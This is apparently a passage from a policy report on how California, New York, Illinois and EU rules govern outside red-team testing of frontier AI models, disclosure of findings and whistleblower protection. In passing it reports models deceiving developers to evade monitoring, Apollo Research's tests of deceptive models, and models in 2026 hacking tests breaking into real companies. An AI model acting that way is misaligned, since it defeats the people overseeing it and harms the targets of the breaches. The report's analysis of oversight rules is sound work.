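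Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have the same access as comparable employees. A developer should give a specific reason each time it refuses access. A general permission to withhold intellectual property, like the one OpenAI has in its agreement with Apollo, makes refusals easier to justify and harder to contest.

They also want the developer to respond in public. A senior employee would be accountable for reviewing the findings, and the company would publish which recommendations it meant to adopt, with a plan and regular progress reports. METR had to produce that kind of record itself for gpt-oss. If a serious concern remained unresolved, the evaluator could take it to the board or another oversight body, and then to a government body if that failed. Nathan Labenz had no such process for raising concerns when he tested GPT-4.

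## Laws and standards on reporting test results

California and the European Union already require the largest developers to report on some of their risk testing. New York will do so from 1 January 2027, and Illinois will add annual audits in 2028. These laws depend less on a company's goodwill than voluntary arrangements do. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, chose their evaluators in 2026 and could offer them worse terms next year. The laws mainly govern what developers report, and only the EU's code deals in any detail with what an outside tester may publish.

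### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Its main reporting duties apply to large developers, defined as those that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier models and artificial intelligence including capacity building (SB 53)*.

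A large developer must publish a transparency report, which can be a system card, by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", and the other steps the developer took under its safety framework.

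The law's wording on evaluators requires very little. A company could comply by writing that two outside organisations had tested the model for biological risks. It wouldn't have to name them, separate their results from its own or mention that they disagreed with its conclusions. It could also write that no outsiders had tested the model, because the law requires large developers to describe their approach to using third parties but not to use any.

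Catastrophic risk is also defined narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must happen in one of a few ways, such as the model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Much of what red teams find, including bias, leaks of personal data and ordinary scams, falls outside this definition.

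SB 53 removes some excuses that companies used in 2025. Google said its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was late because the release was experimental, but the law has no exception for experimental releases. OpenAI could no longer decide for itself that a model isn't a frontier model, as it did with GPT-4.1, because the law defines frontier models by the computing power used to train them. Outsiders will still find it hard to check whether a model meets that definition, since companies often keep the amount of computing power secret.

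A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Readers of the monitoring review at OpenAI had no such assurance. But the company writes the explanation and needn't say whether the missing passage mattered to the conclusions. A company can also easily avoid the duty by leaving a finding out of its published documents, because the law requires only summaries and an omission from a summary doesn't count as a redaction.

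A ban on misleading statements may give testers' findings more legal weight. A developer must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If outside testers had warned a company about a serious biological risk and the company's summary reported no concerns, the testers' private report would be strong evidence against the company. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a large developer.

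Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. A company could therefore use a powerful unreleased model internally for a year without publishing anything about it.

No independent party has to check these documents. A California State Assembly committee's analysis describes amendments that would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, but the final law has no such requirement. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without strong outside verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. That seems likely, because the attorney general would usually need a leak or a complaint to learn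 that a summary had left something out.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models "with systemic risk". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to meet those duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties took effect on 2 August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers a year later.

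The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

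The code requires companies to disclose far more to the regulator than to the public. By the time a company puts a model on the market, it must normally give the European AI Office a Model Report. The report must include a detailed argument that the model's risks are acceptable, all the test results relevant to those risks, how the testers scored them, and what access and resources outside evaluators had. It must also explain whether and how the evaluators' input affected the decision to go ahead. The company may redact this report only where national security law requires it.

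The code requires a company to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary must describe the results and the safeguards at a high level. The company can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards if published. Unlike SB 53, the code doesn't require the company to explain what it removed.

Unlike SB 53, the code requires outside testing. Under its Appendix 3.5, qualified independent evaluators must test the model for each systemic risk, unless the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process or was on the market before the code appeared. To qualify for this exception, the model must have no materially different ways for the risk to arise, no higher benchmark scores than the older model apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk,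 and no known differences that would make it more dangerous. A company can also go without outside evaluators if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still couldn't appoint a qualified one. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

The exception for similar models resembles OpenAI's argument about GPT-4.1, but a company that relies on it must justify it to the AI Office. The public may never see that justification, since such models are also exempt from the published summary. The exception for companies that cannot find qualified evaluators is easier to abuse. Evaluators who need confidential information must agree to protect it, so a company that offered very restrictive terms might find no qualified evaluator willing to accept them.

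The code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most kinds of evaluation, which is longer than some companies have allowed. METR had three weeks with GPT-5, or about 15 business days.

The code leaves confidentiality agreements in place for work done before release. A company includes evaluators' own reports in its Model Report only as far as existing agreements allow, and in a way that lets the evaluators still control the publication of their findings.

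The rules are stronger after release. Unless the model counts as similarly safe, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its chain of thought where available, and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories must not take legal or technical action against these evaluators for testing or publishing, as long as the evaluators meet certain conditions, including following the company's public procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. Under that procedure, the company can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase the risk.

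The code's thirty business days amount to six weeks, while OpenAI's supplier terms state no limit on how long results from a version without safeguards must stay confidential. It isn't clear whether OpenAI would treat a tester on those terms as an evaluator under this part of the code, and the code doesn't cancel contracts. But a regulator could reasonably ask a signatory why its contracted testers had fewer rights than the evaluators it admits after release.

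### One finding under both rules

SB 53 probably would not require the company to publish either result from the hypothetical fraud test, the checkpoint's 12 in 40 or the released model's 5 in 40. A person who uses a model to write scam messages is still directing it, and a single incident is unlikely to cost victims $1 billion, so the company could leave the test out of its transparency report.

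The EU's code might cover the finding, because one of its four specified systemic risks is harmful manipulation, which includes deceiving large populations, particularly over several turns of conversation. A company could argue that helping one fraudster is not manipulation on that scale. If it were right, it would not have to include the test in its Model Report as evidence of that risk.

The rules would require more if the 40 conversations had been about biological weapons, the model had given expert-level help in the same numbers of them, and the company had run the test under its safety framework.

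| Detail | Public under SB 53 | Public under the EU code | Sent to the EU's AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders tested the model | The extent of their involvement | Not necessarily | Yes, with the reasons for choosing them |
| The released model helped in 5 of 40 | A summary of the result, which needn't include the figure | A high-level description | The figure, how testers scored it, and sample conversations |
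| The checkpoint helped in 12 of 40 | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Probably, since the report compares versions |
| The tester's own report | No | No | If one is available and her contract allows it |
| Why the company released the model anyway | Perhaps, in the summary of its assessment | The safeguards, at a high level | A detailed justification |

The AI Office would receive at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test. Five conversations drawn at random from the checkpoint's 40 would have about an 85% chance of including at least one failure. For the released model, with five failures, the chance falls to about 51%. The code also requires companies to add any conversation that materially affects the understanding of a risk, and the AI Office can ask for more random samples.

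The public could learn from both rules together that outsiders had tested the model for biological risk and that some weakness remained, but the two figures could stay private. A customer who wants to know how often the safeguard fails would still need the tester's report.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, came close to requiring more than California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a version that would have required companies to undergo annual independent audits and publish summary reports of them with appropriate redactions. The governor then negotiated changes with lawmakers and signed the amended act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's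 *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version dropped the audits and the whistleblower protections.

The remaining New York requirements are close to those of SB 53. Every frontier developer that offers its models in New York must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* adds that large developers must summarise their risk assessments and the role of third parties, and explain any redactions. From January, large developers must also be registered with the state to develop or operate a frontier model there, and must renew their registration every two years.

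Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, became law on 6 July 2026. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) calls it the first state law to require third-party audits of AI models, and considers it otherwise very similar to the California and New York laws. Large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first count as large, whichever is later.

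Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes Illinois's conditions for audits of AI developers. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The lead auditor must sign a report that covers the methods, any conflicts of interest, the developer's internal controls and any material deviation from the law. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the report must also explain each deviation and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy and send the report to the state's emergency management agency. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as the model is in use plus five years.

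These audits check whether a company obeys the law and follows its own framework. They don't measure how dangerous a model is, so they won't replace red teaming, but they could make summaries of red teaming more reliable. An auditor who read a tester's private report on biological weapons could compare it with the company's published version and report any misleading omission.

An auditor could do much less about the fraud finding if the company's framework didn't cover fraud. The vague wording that SaferAI criticised is a wider problem, because an auditor can't easily accuse a company of breaking its word when it only said it "may consider" a step. Annual audits could encourage companies to make their frameworks vaguer.

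| Rule | When it applies | What the public gets | What goes only to authorities | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | Safety framework; summaries of risk assessments at release | Summaries on internal use; incident reports within 15 days | None required |
| EU Code of Practice | AI Act duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Summaries where necessary | Full Model Report; first incident reports within 2 to 15 days | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |
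| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Safety framework; transparency reports | Incident reports within 72 hours | None required |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Audits from 1 January 2028 | Framework; transparency reports; redacted audit | Summaries on internal use; incident reports within 72 hours | Annual audit |

Two other Californian bills concern who should check AI systems. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and would give developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits over harm. AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors and set rules for their conduct. Neither passed that year. Both could make checks more trustworthy, but neither aimed to give red teamers a right to publish.

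### When a test becomes an incident

Incident rules usually don't cover findings that companies keep private. California's definition of a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. It excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it, so Apollo Research's results on deceptive models would not count.

It's less clear how these rules apply to the break-ins of 2026, when models in hacking tests reached real companies. Most of California's categories require death, injury or an actual catastrophe. A model that guessed a password and looked at some files would probably not qualify, unless it also deceived its developer in a way that greatly increased the risk of catastrophe.

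The EU's code is stricter. If a company learns that its model's involvement led to a serious cybersecurity breach, it must send the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning of the involvement. Google may have had to file such a report about Gemini, depending on whether the breaches counted as serious. The report would have been private, so Google could have followed the strictest of these rules and still told the public nothing for seven weeks. California will publish annual figures on incidents from January 2027, but only anonymised and aggregated ones.

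### Voluntary standards

Voluntary standards can go further than the law, but they depend on companies accepting them. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations, but doesn't oblige developers to publish results. It is mainly useful in negotiations, where an evaluator who asks for the right to describe the limits of her work can point to a standard that other evaluators share. The company may then find it harder to hire someone less demanding.

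The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to share information with each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. It has also published guidance on third-party assessments. Neither the agreement nor the guidance requires publication. If an NDA stops a tester from warning a rival developer about a shared weakness, the company she works for could still pass on the warning under the agreement, but only to other members.

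Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" in *Frontier AI Auditing*, ranging from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. Readers could use a published level to judge how much confidence an audit deserved, which few system cards now let them do. But a company could truthfully advertise a high level while keeping its worst result in a private report, so the levels would work best alongside a duty to publish the main findings.

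President Trump signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, it includes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An external auditor who reports only to a board committee would give directors better information, which might have helped the OpenAI board member who hadn't tried GPT-4, but the public would not see the auditor's findings.

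### What an NDA cannot forbid

Some laws override confidentiality agreements, mostly so that people can speak to the authorities. SB 53 bars frontier developers from making contracts that stop a "covered employee" from telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company that the developer has broken the law or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger. Developers can't retaliate against employees for these reports, and large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and tell their directors every quarter what was reported through it.

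SB 53 defines a covered employee as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The definition doesn't specify the employer, so a METR employee who assesses such risks at Anthropic might argue that it covers her. The rest of the section weakens that argument, because it refers to notices in the developer's workplaces and to managers with authority over the employee. A freelance red teamer has an even weaker claim because she isn't an employee. SB 53 probably wouldn't have protected Nathan Labenz had it been in force when he took his concerns about GPT-4 to a board member.

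New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, covers individual independent contractors as well as employees. It protects them from retaliation for telling a public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, which makes the loss of the RAISE Act's own protections less serious for testers than it first appears. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects individuals from liability under trade secret law if they reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law, but it doesn't mention claims for breach of contract. A US Securities and Exchange Commission rule bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people reporting possible securities violations to the Commission. A tester could rely on that rule if she believed a company had misled investors about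 a model's safety.

The EU offers the broadest protection. Its whistleblower directive covers self-employed people and the staff of contractors and suppliers, and a contract can't waive the rights it grants. The AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive also protects public disclosure in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act on a report or the danger is imminent. The code of practice lists, as an example of a healthy safety culture, not retaliating against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that they gained while working for the company. That wording fits outside testers well, but because it is only an example, it doesn't firmly commit companies to the practice.

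The code's lead drafters still saw gaps in the law and recommended that the AI Office set up its own whistleblower channel. The office opened one in November 2025. In the United States, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a Senate bill introduced in May 2025, would protect independent contractors as well as employees.

Almost all of these laws protect reports to an authority but not blog posts, and they require a suspected breach of law or a serious danger. The fraud problem the tester found would usually involve neither. She has learned that a product helps criminals more often than its maker admits, and if the maker's statements aren't misleading enough to break a law, her NDA can stop her from disclosing this.

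### Researchers who sign no agreement

A researcher who tests a released model from an ordinary account has not signed an NDA, but she has accepted the company's terms of service. Those terms often forbid things red teamers do, such as trying to get round safeguards. The company could close her account or threaten to sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that companies protect good-faith researchers from both.

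Under the proposed legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue over research that follows the usual rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. The technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts. Automated systems that look for misuse can't easily distinguish a researcher from a criminal, so the paper suggests that companies let universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers, or at least give researchers a fair way to appeal a suspension. If the company alone decided who counted as a researcher, it could favour people unlikely to embarrass it.

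Companies have adopted parts of this proposal. After seeing an early draft, OpenAI extended its existing protection for security researchers to some research on model safety. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a standard safe harbour statement for AI research that its clients can adopt. The EU code's ban on retaliation is a stronger safe harbour because the AI Office can look into whether signatories respect it. But it protects evaluators who are given access under the code, and the company sets the criteria for choosing them. If the company turns down a researcher and she runs the same tests from her own account, she may not have the same protection.

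Jailbreak bounties like Anthropic's also give a researcher permission to attack the safeguards, but only under an NDA. The safe harbour that Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed would give her that permission without an NDA. She could run the 40 fraud conversations on launch day, report her findings to the company, and publish after a reasonable delay.
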